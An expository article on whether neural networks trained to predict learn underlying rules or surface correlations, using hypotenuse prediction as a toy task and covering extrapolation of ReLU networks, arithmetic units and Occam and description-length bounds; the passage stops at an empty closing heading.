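# Learning a rule or learning surface correlations: the Pythagoras argument and the toy tasks that test it

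## The argument and the terms it needs

The Pythagoras argument is an informal argument about what neural networks learn when trained to make predictions. Pythagoras's theorem gives the long side of any right triangle from the two short ones. A program that applies the theorem is always right, while a program that has only stored a list of triangles, or picked up a rough pattern in them, will eventually make a mistake. The conclusion is that a network trained hard enough to predict the long side well should end up computing the theorem. Most people who make this argument are thinking of the large networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learned by predicting the next word of a text. The triangle stands in for whatever in the world makes one word follow another.

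Nobody can write down the rule behind ordinary text, so the argument is hard to test there. Researchers therefore often use toy tasks, which are small artificial problems where the experimenter knows the true rule and controls the data. Examples include predicting the long side of a right triangle and predicting legal moves in the board game Othello, the task researchers used for the well-known network Othello-GPT.

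### Training a network on triangles

The two short sides of a right triangle, its legs, have lengths a and b. The long side, the hypotenuse, has length c = √(a² + b²). The training set is a list of triangles with a, b and the correct c for each. A neural network takes a and b as input, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. It repeats this through several layers until it outputs a single number, its prediction of c.

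The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The experimenter measures the errors with a loss, a single number that grows with them (for lengths, often the average squared difference between the predicted and the correct c). Training then changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped to establish the method, described one such step in an interview with Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. His example is a network that sorts pictures into birds and non-birds. If the network puts the chance of a bird at 55 percent and the picture shows a bird, training shifts every parameter slightly, so that the figure rises to something like 55.001 percent. An algorithm called backpropagation works out the direction of the shift for all the parameters at once, and the computer repeats the step over a very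 large number of examples.

Pythagoras's theorem is not part of this procedure. Training lowers the loss on the listed triangles, and any parameter setting with a low loss is good enough. Such settings can be very different from each other, and an extreme training set makes the difference easy to see. Suppose the experimenter has a hundred triangles with sides 3-4-5, 6-8-10, 9-12-15 and so on up to 300-400-500, all enlarged copies of the first. The experimenter trains on eighty of them and sets aside the other twenty.

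One way to succeed on the eighty is to use a lookup table, which stores the training examples with their answers and nothing that links one entry to another. It gets every one of the eighty right but has no answers for the twenty. A network always outputs some number, so one that works like a lookup table will also output a number for the twenty, but it would be correct only by luck. Fitting examples one by one like this is called memorisation.

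Another way is to multiply the longer leg by 1.25. This works for all hundred triangles, both the eighty and the twenty, because they have the same shape. The constant ratio is a surface correlation, meaning a regularity in the training data that predicts the answer there without being the rule that produces it. A procedure built on such a correlation is a shortcut, and it fails when the correlation doesn't hold. For legs of 5 and 12, the shortcut gives 15 instead of the correct answer, 13.

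The remaining way is to compute √(a² + b²). This is the rule, meaning a short computation that gives the right answer for every input in the domain, whether or not it appeared in training.

The twenty triangles that the experimenter put aside form a held-out test set, used to measure generalisation, which means correct prediction on inputs that were not in the training data. These twenty come from the same source as the eighty training triangles, so they test the network in distribution. The 5-12-13 triangle comes from a different source and tests it out of distribution. So would a triangle with legs of 3,000 and 4,000, which has the familiar shape but is far larger than anything in training. A good score on an in-distribution held-out test rules out the lookup table but not the shortcut, which scores 20 out of 20.

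The hundred similar triangles are a contrived example of a common problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many known failures of neural networks to procedures that do well on standard tests but break down under harder conditions. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that researchers trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training set, but the researchers noticed that it was more likely to output "malignant" when the picture contained a ruler, because in their data the pictures with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. Mitchell also describes a model that seemed able to judge whether one sentence implied another but relied heavily on how many words the two had in common.

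The lesion researchers could only discover by chance that their network relied on the ruler. The main attraction of toy tasks is that they remove this dependence on luck. Anyone who knows the Pythagorean theorem can construct a triangle for which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, then compare the network's output with the true answer.

### Where the argument comes from

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the next token. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* describes training as a guessing game that the model plays over and over, and its title sums up the dispute fairly. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the paper that introduced the Othello experiment, defines surface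 statistics as a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process generating the sequence. The alternative is a world model, an internal representation of the state of things and of the rules that produce the data. Mitchell reports that language researchers surveyed in 2022 split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

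Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known general form of the argument in March 2023. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well requires a model to understand "the underlying reality" that produced it. Hinton argues that a big table of phrases is enough to guess "chips" after "fish and", but that making the best possible prediction when the next word begins the answer to a question, for instance, requires understanding the question.

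Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, takes the other side. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says that experts can train a language model on common questions, but there are always many rarer ones on which it produces nonsense. According to Brown University (2026), where he lectured in April, he regards the approach as essentially a dead end. Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning, called language models "n-gram models on steroids" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). An n-gram model predicts each word from the few words before it, using counts of how often words have followed one another. He calls what large language models do "approximate retrieval".

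LeCun and Kambhampati object to different things. LeCun accepts that a system can pick up the structure of its data by learning to predict, and he spent more than a decade trying to make this work with video. He objects to predicting every detail of the input, whereas a scientist would first find a representation that leaves out whatever nobody can predict. Kambhampati's doubt bears more directly on the Pythagoras argument, because he thinks a model can be right very often without having the procedure that makes the answers right. He has kept this view as the models have improved. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), published after an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, he says that "we are in wondrous times" but also that most of the time the models "probably are not learning the algorithm". The dispute is now about how the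 systems get hard questions right rather than whether they do.

The triangle example also appears in an anonymous forum thread. One participant wrote that the most efficient way for a network to predict Pythagorean results would be to reverse engineer the function, rather than model statistical relationships between inputs and results. Another replied that the network would merely tune its parameters on the training triples until they represented the theorem, which was "just encoding" and not understanding. This reply doesn't refute the argument. If the encoding gives the right hypotenuse for every triangle, and does so by a short computation, then the network has learned the rule. Whether it also understands the theorem is a separate question.

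Since Sutskever's interview, predicting text has become only part of how developers train large models. The other major part is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out sequences of steps and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The 2025 post *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* gives the example of Grok 4, which used half of its training computation for reinforcement learning. The Pythagoras argument is about the prediction part of training.

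### Three claims in one

People usually present the argument as a single thought, but it combines three claims that can come apart:

1. A model that has the rule predicts better than a model that has a lookup table or a shortcut.
2. Training a network to predict well tends to produce a model that has the rule.
3. An experimenter can tell whether it did.

The claim that the rule predicts better compares finished models, and for triangles anyone can check it by hand. On the hundred similar triangles, and on any held-out set from the same source, the rule and the 1.25 shortcut predict equally well. The rule predicts better only on data that include triangles of other shapes. Whether one model predicts better than another depends on the inputs, so an argument that doesn't specify them can look stronger than it is.

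The claim that training produces a network that has the rule can be false even where the rule would predict best. Once a network has memorised the eighty training triangles, its loss on them is close to zero, and the errors that drive the small steps have almost disappeared. The rule would do better on other triangles, but those don't contribute to the loss. Hinton's reasoning about understanding applies to the best possible prediction, yet elsewhere in the interview with Mounk he says that training may not reach the very best connection strengths, only very good ones. To get from "the best predictor has the rule" to "the trained network has the rule", one must also assume that very good predictors have it too, or that networks tend to learn rules when several solutions fit the data. Such a tendency is called an inductive bias, and experiments are needed to find out whether networks have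 the right one.

There is evidence that the step can fail. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) write in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* that a language model trained to multiply numbers of a certain length quickly loses its ability to guess well on longer ones. The schoolbook method of multiplication works at any length, so a model that had learned it and could carry it out reliably would not get worse in this way. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is compatible with his 2023 remark, which was about what very good prediction requires rather than what trained models actually do.

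The remaining claim is that an experimenter can tell whether a model has learned the rule or a shortcut. The obvious method is to change the inputs so that the rule still works but the suspected shortcut does not. Kambhampati's group did this with Blocksworld, a planning problem in which the solver must list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. They obscured the names of the objects and actions and changed nothing else. Ordinary planning programs have no trouble with the change. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems in the original wording and 1 of 600 in the disguised one, a very clear sign that it depended on familiar words. Its successor o1-preview, one of the first models trained to write out intermediate steps, went from 587 to 317. That result is harder to interpret, because a model that only matched problems to familiar wording should have done far worse,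 and one that reliably applied a planning procedure should have done almost as well as before. Both models are long out of date, but any test that looks only at outputs can produce an intermediate score like this.

An experimenter can also look inside the network. This might be necessary because two networks can reach the same loss, even the lowest possible, and still work differently inside. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, a paper from March 2026, shows this by comparing transformers, the design behind current language models, with recurrent networks, an older design. The task was to predict the steps of a walker heading for a target on a grid, and both kinds of network reached the lowest possible loss. In the transformers, one stage of processing held a clear representation of the walker's situation, which later layers turned into a prediction.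 The recurrent networks had no such separate stage.

Examining a network's internal activity can also mislead. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) argues that a world model counts as learned only if no simple function could have extracted it directly from the input data. In the triangle task, for example, suppose the experimenter gives the network a² and b² instead of a and b, then finds that a² + b² is easy to extract from the network's internal activity. This would reveal little about what the network learned, because the sum was just as easy to extract from the input.

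## Three ways to predict a hypotenuse, compared in numbers

The size of the rule's advantage over its rivals depends on which triangles are tested. One rival is a lookup table that stores the hypotenuse for all 100 pairs of whole-number legs from 1 to 10. For other triangles, it returns the hypotenuse stored for the nearest pair, so legs of 3.4 and 7.6 get the entry for 3 and 8.

A fitted approximation stores no triangles at all. A good one is

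c ≈ 0.9604 × longer leg + 0.3978 × shorter leg

Engineers use formulas of this kind in fast digital circuits, where squaring numbers and taking roots takes time. With these two constants, the error is at most 3.96 percent, the lowest maximum possible for a formula of this form.

| Legs | Nearest entry in the lookup table | Fitted approximation | Formula √(a² + b²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 8.54 | 8.88 | 8.54 |
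| 3.4 and 7.6 | 8.54 | 8.65 | 8.33 |
| 5 and 12 | 11.18 | 13.51 | 13 |
| 30 and 40 | 14.14 | 50.35 | 50 |

The lookup table is as accurate as the formula for the leg lengths it contains. For legs of 3.4 and 7.6, it still beats the approximation, which is near its worst for triangles of that shape. If the leg lengths are plotted as the coordinates of a point, the hypotenuse is the point's distance from the origin, so the table's error can't exceed the distance from that point to the nearest entry. Within a grid of whole numbers, that distance is at most 0.71. A grid ten times finer would reduce the limit to 0.07 but would need 8,281 entries instead of 100. A finer grid doesn't help outside its range, where the table gives 14.14 for every triangle with both legs longer than 10.

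For a triangle of a given shape, the approximation has the same percentage error at any size, because doubling both legs doubles both its output and the true hypotenuse. It is 0.7 percent too long for legs of 30 and 40, and also for legs of 3,000 and 4,000. It is rarely exact, but its error is never large, whereas the shortcut of multiplying the longer leg by 1.25 is right for only one shape. Only the formula is right for every triangle, apart from computer rounding.

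### Applying the computation twice

Finding the diagonal of a box takes two hypotenuse calculations, one for the diagonal of a face and another with that diagonal and the remaining edge as legs. For a box of 5 by 5 by 12, the formula gives √194, or 13.93. The approximation gives 13.51 for legs of 5 and 12, then 14.97 for legs of 13.51 and 5. That is 7.5 percent too long, almost twice its worst error on a single triangle, because the second calculation starts with a leg that is already too long and then overestimates the hypotenuse again.

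Starting with the square face instead gives 6.79 for the face and 14.23 for the box. The formula gives 13.93 in either order, because squaring the face diagonal undoes the square root. The approximation gives two different lengths for the same diagonal, so someone who didn't know the true length could still tell that it isn't the rule.

The lookup table can also get the diagonal of a box wrong, even when all three edges are in its range. For an 8 by 9 by 10 box, its entry for 8 and 9 is correct at 12.04. But 12.04 is longer than any leg in the table, so the second lookup, for 12.04 and 10, returns 14.14 instead of 15.65.

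Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, derive a general bound for chains of approximate steps. In its simplest form, each step adds an error of at most ε and can magnify an error in its input by a factor of at most L. After n steps the total error is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

An exact step has ε = 0, so a chain of exact steps stays exact at any length. For approximate steps, L determines how fast the error can grow. With ε = 0.0001 and L = 2, the bound after twenty steps is about 105, too large for the answer to be relied on. For the hypotenuse, L is only 1, because lengthening a leg by a millimetre lengthens the hypotenuse by at most a millimetre. The same ε then leads to an error of at most 0.002 after twenty steps. Chaining is therefore a good reason to want the rule, but a much stronger one when L is 2 than when it is 1.

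### What a ReLU network computes between its training points

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their non-linear function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit in the network applies ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With a single input, the graph of one unit is flat on one side of a bend and a straight slope on the other. Adding up many such graphs, or feeding them into further layers, produces more bends, but the pieces between them are always straight, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear.

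The fitted approximation is piecewise linear too, with its only bend where the legs are equal. A network with three ReLU units can compute it exactly for any positive legs a and b:

0.3978 × ReLU(a) + 0.9604 × ReLU(b) + 0.5626 × ReLU(a − b)

The approximation is thus a fair stand-in for what a very small network could learn. A larger network can use more pieces to get closer to the formula, but it can't follow a curve exactly.

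A straight line joining the points of the curve x² at x = p and x = q lies above the curve by (x − p)(q − x) between them. This gap is largest halfway, where it equals h²/4, with h = q − p. For other smooth curves f, the gap is at most h² · max|f''|/8, where the second derivative f'' measures how sharply the curve bends. For x² the second derivative is 2, which gives h²/4 again. Halving h, the distance between bends in the straight-line approximation, cuts this error to a quarter.

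The hypotenuse is an easy curve to approximate by this measure. When one leg is fixed at 3 and the other varies, the second derivative of the hypotenuse c is 9/c³. With bends one unit apart, the error is at most 0.042 as the other leg goes from 0 to 1, and at most 0.002 as it goes from 8 to 9. For x², the maximum error is 0.25 on every one-unit interval.

Trained networks do worse than the best possible arrangement of straight pieces. Shifting each line down by half its largest gap would halve the error, and Rocha and colleagues compared networks trained on x² with this ideal. The networks' errors were between 1.3 and 14.9 times as large. In another experiment, they trained a network of twelve units on x² between −3 and 3, increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of bends in use only rose from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement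 came from placing the bends better, which training can do only where there are data to show how the curve turns.

### Outside the training data

Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, trained an eight-unit ReLU network on x² with inputs between 0 and 1. It fitted the curve closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.00005. Between 1 and 2, its output continued in a straight line while the true curve bent away from it, because no training data beyond 1 required another bend.

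Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that a ReLU network of any fixed size becomes linear far enough out in any direction. They also proved that a network built with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, approaches a constant. According to *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025), the tanh network approaches that constant exponentially fast.

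"Far enough" could still mean very far. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that it usually doesn't. Their Theorem 1 concerns a ReLU network f with two layers, trained to minimise the squared error. Pick any direction v, go out to the point tv, and take a further step of length h in the same direction. As t grows,

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β · h

where the slope β is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of β once t is of the order of 1/ε. The proof assumes an idealised network that is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random parameters and learns in infinitely small steps.

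Ordinary networks behave much the same way. Xu and colleagues trained networks with two and four layers on inputs no larger than 1, then followed their outputs outward along thousands of random directions. Starting at the edge of the training data, the outputs were nearly straight lines in more than 96 percent of cases, with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect line.

A network that continues in straight lines can only be right about functions that do the same. The experiments bear this out for four kinds of target:

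- Quadratic functions, such as the sum of the squared inputs, curve upward along every ray from the origin. The networks failed on them outside the training range.
- Sums of cosines go up and down forever. The networks failed on these too.
- Sums of square roots flatten out as the inputs grow, and the networks failed again.
- The L1 norm, which is the sum of the inputs with any minus signs removed, doubles when all inputs double. With suitable training settings, the networks extrapolated it correctly.

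The hypotenuse is not on this list, so the following is an inference from the theorem. Like the L1 norm, the hypotenuse doubles when both legs double. Triangles with legs of 3 and 4, 6 and 8, and 9 and 12 have hypotenuses of 5, 10 and 15, so for this shape the hypotenuse grows linearly with the legs. A network that has the right slope for this shape at the edge of its data can stay close to the truth for much larger triangles of the same shape without computing a square root.

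The squared hypotenuse, a² + b², is the simplest of the quadratic functions on which the networks failed. It quadruples when both legs double. When both legs are 10, it equals 200 and is rising at a rate of 40 per unit added to both legs. A network that keeps this slope predicts 600 at (20, 20) instead of 800, and 3,800 at (100, 100) instead of 20,000. Extending the hypotenuse itself in a straight line gives 28.28 at (20, 20), which is correct. Whether a network extrapolates can therefore depend on whether it has to predict the hypotenuse or its square.

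Suppose a network squares the legs, adds the squares and takes the root, but continues both the squaring and root functions in straight lines beyond its training data. At (20, 20), its squares add up to 600 instead of 800. If the training data for the root step ended at 200, that step turns 600 into 28.28, the correct hypotenuse, because the two errors cancel exactly. A correct hypotenuse far outside the training data therefore doesn't prove that the network squared the legs correctly.

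The theorem guarantees a straight line, but the line can have the wrong slope. A tanh network's predictions would level off, so it would miss every large hypotenuse. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained small networks on one of the simplest linear tasks, returning the number they received. After training on numbers between −5 and 5, the networks lost accuracy on numbers out to −20 and 20 whichever non-linear function they used, though some functions did much worse than others. Xu and colleagues had better results with linear targets when the training data covered all directions, but the errors became much larger when they restricted the data to some directions. For triangles, a direction is a shape, so training on only one shape doesn't determine the slopes for the others.

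### Does only the exact rule generalise?

Failures like these lead Rocha and colleagues to the sweeping conclusion that a model generalises outside its training data only if what it computes is "structurally equivalent" to the process that produced the data. They don't count a fitted approximation as equivalent, however accurate it is.

In one of their illustrations, they gave a network of twelve ReLU units the angle of a point on a circle of radius 1 and trained it to return the point's two coordinates. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the coordinates must add up to 1. The network's outputs traced a polygon with twelve corners instead of a circle, and their distance from the centre was wrong by up to 0.08. This error occurred inside the training range, where more units would have reduced it but not removed it.

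Their results outside the training range also fit the claim. A ReLU network extrapolates with almost no error when trained on |x|, which consists of two straight pieces, but not when trained on x². Switching to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, doesn't help. A network with 64 GELU units that they trained on x² for inputs between −3 and 3 returned about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000.

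The hypotenuse is not a piecewise linear function of the legs. If we plot the leg lengths of all right triangles with a hypotenuse of 1, the points form a quarter circle, whereas a piecewise linear function would give straight segments. By the criterion of Rocha and colleagues, a ReLU network should therefore fail to predict the hypotenuse outside the data. Yet a network with three units can stay within 3.96 percent of the true value, however far the triangle is from the data.

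More units do better. Divide the quarter circle of possible directions into equal wedges of angle w and use one linear formula in each. With the best constants, the largest error is tan²(w/4), as a fraction of the true length:

| Wedges | ReLU units needed | Largest error at any distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.96% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.97% |
| 8 | 9 | 0.24% |

Each doubling of the wedges cuts the error to about a quarter, for triangles of every size. Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem, and they list results that would refute it. One such result would be a network that, with more data or parameters, keeps improving outside its training data on a target it can't represent exactly. The wedge calculation shows that the necessary parameters exist for the hypotenuse, but showing that training finds them would take an experiment.

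Whether the claim holds depends on what "generalise" means. The claim is nearly true by definition if generalising means giving exactly the right answer everywhere. If it means staying about as accurate outside the data as inside, the hypotenuse is a counterexample, and a better guide is the condition of Xu and colleagues that the target be nearly straight along rays from the origin. The stricter meaning matters for some questions about triangles, such as whether a hypotenuse is a whole number. An error of half a unit is enough to make an approximation useless for that question, and one that is up to 0.24 percent off can be wrong by that much once the hypotenuse is longer than about 207.

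### Building the arithmetic into the network

If a network extrapolates poorly because it fits curves with straight pieces, the experimenter can add the curved terms to its inputs. Pastore and Carnini gave their network x² as well as x, and it did far better between 1 and 2. Similarly, a network that receives a² and b² only has to add them to get the squared hypotenuse. Xu and colleagues put the non-linear part of the force law into the inputs of a network that modelled objects attracting one another by gravity. In each case the network extrapolates better because someone who knew the rule worked out the non-linear part.

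Trask and colleagues designed the neural arithmetic logic unit, or NALU, to learn which operation to apply. It has two branches and a learned gate that mixes them. The first branch computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Training pushes the weights towards −1, 0 or 1, so that each input is subtracted, ignored or added. The second branch takes the logarithms of the inputs, sums them with the same weights, and exponentiates the result. Since adding logarithms multiplies numbers, a weight of 1 in this branch means multiplication, −1 means division, and 0.5 gives a square root.

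In principle, NALU layers can compute a hypotenuse. If the network receives each leg twice, one layer can multiply each leg by its copy, another can add the two products, and a third can take the square root with a weight of 0.5. Trask and colleagues tested the operations separately on numbers outside the training range, scaling the errors so that an untrained network scores 100. The best ordinary network scored 47.0 on squares and 10.3 on square roots, while the NALU scored 0.0 on both.

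Later researchers found the unit hard to train. *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance* (2019) found that it could need many attempts from different random starting points to reach the exact solution, especially for multiplication and division. Schlör, Ring and Hotho (2020) pointed out in *iNALU* that it can't multiply or divide negative numbers correctly, because taking the logarithm requires dropping the sign. In a review, *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021) reported that the gate often settles on the wrong branch and that nobody had solved division. Several of the improved designs restrict the weights to whole numbers, so they have trouble with square roots.

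A network whose parts can express a rule directly may still not find it in training. Curry (2025), in *The Domain Mixed Unit*, lists success rates on a benchmark in which a unit has to learn a single operation on two numbers. The original unit, the NALU, learned addition in 0 to 80 percent of runs and multiplication in 0 to 84 percent, depending on the range of the training numbers. It never learned division. Curry's own unit succeeds every time on all four operations, but he fixes in advance how it combines the two inputs, which leaves only two gate values to learn. When training has to find the combination too, the unit succeeds much less often. Curry lists adding such units to language models as future work. *Sketchpad* (2026), which describes a newer approach to arithmetic in a small model that handles images and text, notes that none of the earlier neural designs it reviews is exact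 by construction.

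## Why a short rule needs fewer examples

A network that can compute a rule can usually compute many other functions too. The training examples have to eliminate the wrong ones, which takes more examples when there are more candidates. There are far fewer short rules than possible lookup tables, because a short rule has to be written as a short string and there are only so many of those. A standard proof from learning theory converts the number of candidates into a number of examples.

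### Counting hypotheses

In modular addition, the inputs are two whole numbers x and y from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder when x + y is divided by 113. For 60 and 70, the answer is 17. There are 113², or 12,769, possible input pairs, which is few enough to list in full.

Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set H of candidate functions, called hypotheses, that includes the right one. The experimenter draws m examples at random, with repeats allowed, and the learner picks any hypothesis that fits them all. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on another random draw.

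A hypothesis with an error above ε fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m of them with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm). This chance is no larger than δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis that fits them all has an error of at most ε. This is the Occam bound, named after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that a hypothesis is unlikely to have fitted the examples by luck if it takes far fewer bits to write down than there are examples.

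Suppose the learner knows that the answer has the form ux + vy + w, again as a remainder after division by 113, but doesn't know the three whole numbers u, v and w. There are 113³ such formulas. With ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,900 examples. If the learner instead considers every possible table of answers, there are 113 options for each of the 12,769 entries, and the bound is about six million examples. That is far more than the number of input pairs, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for tables.

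| Hypotheses | Number of hypotheses | Examples according to the bound | Examples that are really enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas ux + vy + w | 1,442,897 | about 1,900 | 4 |
| All tables | 113^12,769 | about 6 million | about 60,000 |

The last column shows that the bound is very conservative, because it allows for hypotheses that are wrong only slightly more than 1 percent of the time, which are hard to rule out. Two different formulas of this kind agree on at most one input pair in 113, so a single random example almost always rules out a wrong one. After four random examples, there is a more than 99 percent chance that only the right formula is left.

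With a table, by contrast, the learner can't work out one entry from the others, so it has to see almost every pair. As it sees more pairs, more of the random draws are repeats. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, compare this to collecting coupons, in which a complete set of n takes about n · ln n draws. For the full table of 12,769 entries, the exact formula gives an average of about 128,000 draws.

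### Counting bits instead

The learner with the 113³ formulas had an unfair advantage because it was told what kind of formula to look for. A different version of the bound doesn't need this hint. It assigns each hypothesis a length ℓ, the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed language where no hypothesis's string is the beginning of another's. The values of 2^(−ℓ) then add up to at most 1, so at most 2^k hypotheses have a length of k bits or less.

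The proof needs only one change. Instead of treating all hypotheses alike, it allows a hypothesis of length ℓ a failure probability of δ · 2^(−ℓ), and these still add up to at most δ. The result, in the form given by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, is that a hypothesis that fits all m examples has an error of at most

(ℓ · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

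The three numbers u, v and w take 21 bits together, and a full table takes about 87,000. One more bit can indicate whether a formula or a table follows. A learner that accepts both and picks the shortest hypothesis that fits will choose one of at most 22 bits, because the right formula has that length. Adding all those tables to the set of hypotheses therefore raises the number of examples it needs only from 1,900 to about 2,000. Yang, Li and colleagues similarly point out that making the set a million times larger adds only about 20 bits.

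Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) showed in *Occam's razor* that any fast method that finds a nearly shortest hypothesis is enough for learning. In a textbook chapter also called *Occam's Razor*, Kearns and Vazirani define "nearly" to mean that the hypothesis may get longer as the number of examples grows, but its length must grow more slowly than in proportion to that number. A stored list of examples doesn't qualify, because every new example adds the same number of bits.

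Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, extended the argument to ReLU networks. They proved that a short program in a simple programming language can be turned into a network whose parameters have a short description. If such a program produced the data, the network with the shortest description that fits the data will also predict new cases well. One example is deciding whether a number up to N is prime. After n random examples, the error is of the order of (ln N)/n. Always answering "not prime" is wrong for only about one number in ln N, so the network has to do better than that to count as detecting primes. This takes many more than (ln N)² examples, and (ln N)² is about 190 when N is a million. The theorem applies to the network with the shortest description that fits, and ordinary training may find a different one.

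### Bits for the model and bits for its errors

The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, drops the requirement we have used so far, that a hypothesis must fit the data perfectly. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald writes that the best hypothesis minimizes the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the number needed to describe the data with its help. When a hypothesis predicts the data well, the second description only has to list small corrections.

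A table lists the hypotenuses of 1,000 right triangles to three decimals. The legs are no longer than 10, so each hypotenuse is at most 14.142 and has one of 14,142 possible values. If the recipient already has the legs, the table only needs to encode the hypotenuses. Each takes log₂ 14,142, or about 13.8 bits, so all 1,000 take about 13,800 bits.

A program that computes √(a² + b²) might take 200 bits. It leaves no errors to correct, so the whole description is 200 bits whether there are 1,000 triangles or a million. The table is shorter for up to 14 triangles, and the program is shorter for 15 or more.

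The fitted approximation with the constants 0.9604 and 0.3978 lies in between. It narrows each hypotenuse down to a range of at most about 1,170 values, so picking the right one takes a correction of up to 10.2 bits. If the approximation itself also takes 200 bits, the total for 1,000 triangles is at most 10,400 bits. The approximation captures part of the real relationship between the sides, but most of the information in the table remains in the corrections.

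Freeborn (2026) bases a definition of understanding on the same idea in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than listing the data and predicts better than chance. A system that only memorises its training data has compressed nothing, so by his definition it has no understanding.

If the ruler adds normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, even the correct formula misses most of the recorded values, and each correction takes about 5.4 bits. The formula's total rises from 200 to about 5,600 bits, and this total becomes shorter than the table after 24 triangles instead of 15. Storing the errors in the model would move 5.4 bits per triangle from the corrections to the model without shortening the total, and the stored errors would be useless for new triangles.

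Noise can also hide the difference between the rule and an approximation. The approximation is off by at most 0.56 for these triangles. If the ruler's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, using the approximation instead of the formula would add less than one bit per triangle, so it would take many more triangles to justify a longer but exact formula.

The Occam bound also becomes weaker when the right hypothesis makes mistakes on the training data, because a single mistake no longer eliminates a candidate and the learner has to compare error rates. The gap between a candidate's error rate on the examples and its true error rate then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. Zhao's bound requires about 97,000 examples, instead of 1,900, to measure the error of all 113³ formulas to within one percentage point.

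### Why good prediction is compression

Log loss, the standard loss for training language models, links prediction to description length. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, its log loss is −log₂ p, which is also the number of bits that an efficient code based on the model's predictions needs for that answer. An answer with a probability of one half takes one bit, and an answer with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. A model that predicts text better therefore also compresses it better. Squared error similarly measures the bits needed to correct the model's predictions when the noise follows a normal distribution.

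Ordinary training reduces only the number of bits needed to describe the errors. A network that has memorised the 1,000 noiseless triangles and one that has learned the formula both need almost no corrections. They differ in the bits needed to describe the model, which the loss doesn't include unless the experimenter adds a penalty for them. So description length explains why a learner that prefers short models should arrive at the rule, but it doesn't show that neural networks prefer short models.

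It's also unclear how to count the bits in a trained network. A thousand 32-bit parameters take 32,000 bits, more than twice as many as the table of hypotenuses, even if the function they compute is simple. One solution is for a sender and a recipient to start with identical untrained networks and the same list of inputs. The sender encodes the first answer using the network's prediction, the recipient decodes it, and both train their networks on it before going on to the next answer. They end up with the same trained network without sending any parameters. The length of the whole message is the sum of the log losses, each measured before the network trained on that example.

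For modular addition, this method shows that needing few examples and having a short description amount to the same thing. A learner that can only guess among the 113 possible answers needs 6.8 bits to be told the right one. An ideal learner that considers only formulas usually knows u, v and w after three examples, so it needs only 20.5 bits in total, the same number it takes to write down u, v and w. A learner that fills in a table needs 6.8 bits for every new pair, or 87,000 bits for the whole table.

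Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, tried this method on 540 networks trained to classify small photographs. They took the length of the message and subtracted the bits needed to encode the same labels with the final network, which leaves an estimate of the bits for the model. Across the networks, this estimate had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error. An earlier measure of the information in the parameters had a correlation of only 0.08 when the gap was in classification error. Some of the 0.92 correlation is built in, because the message length depends on predictions for images the network hadn't trained on yet. The estimate is still useful because researchers can calculate it from the training data alone.

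### No free lunch, and the reply

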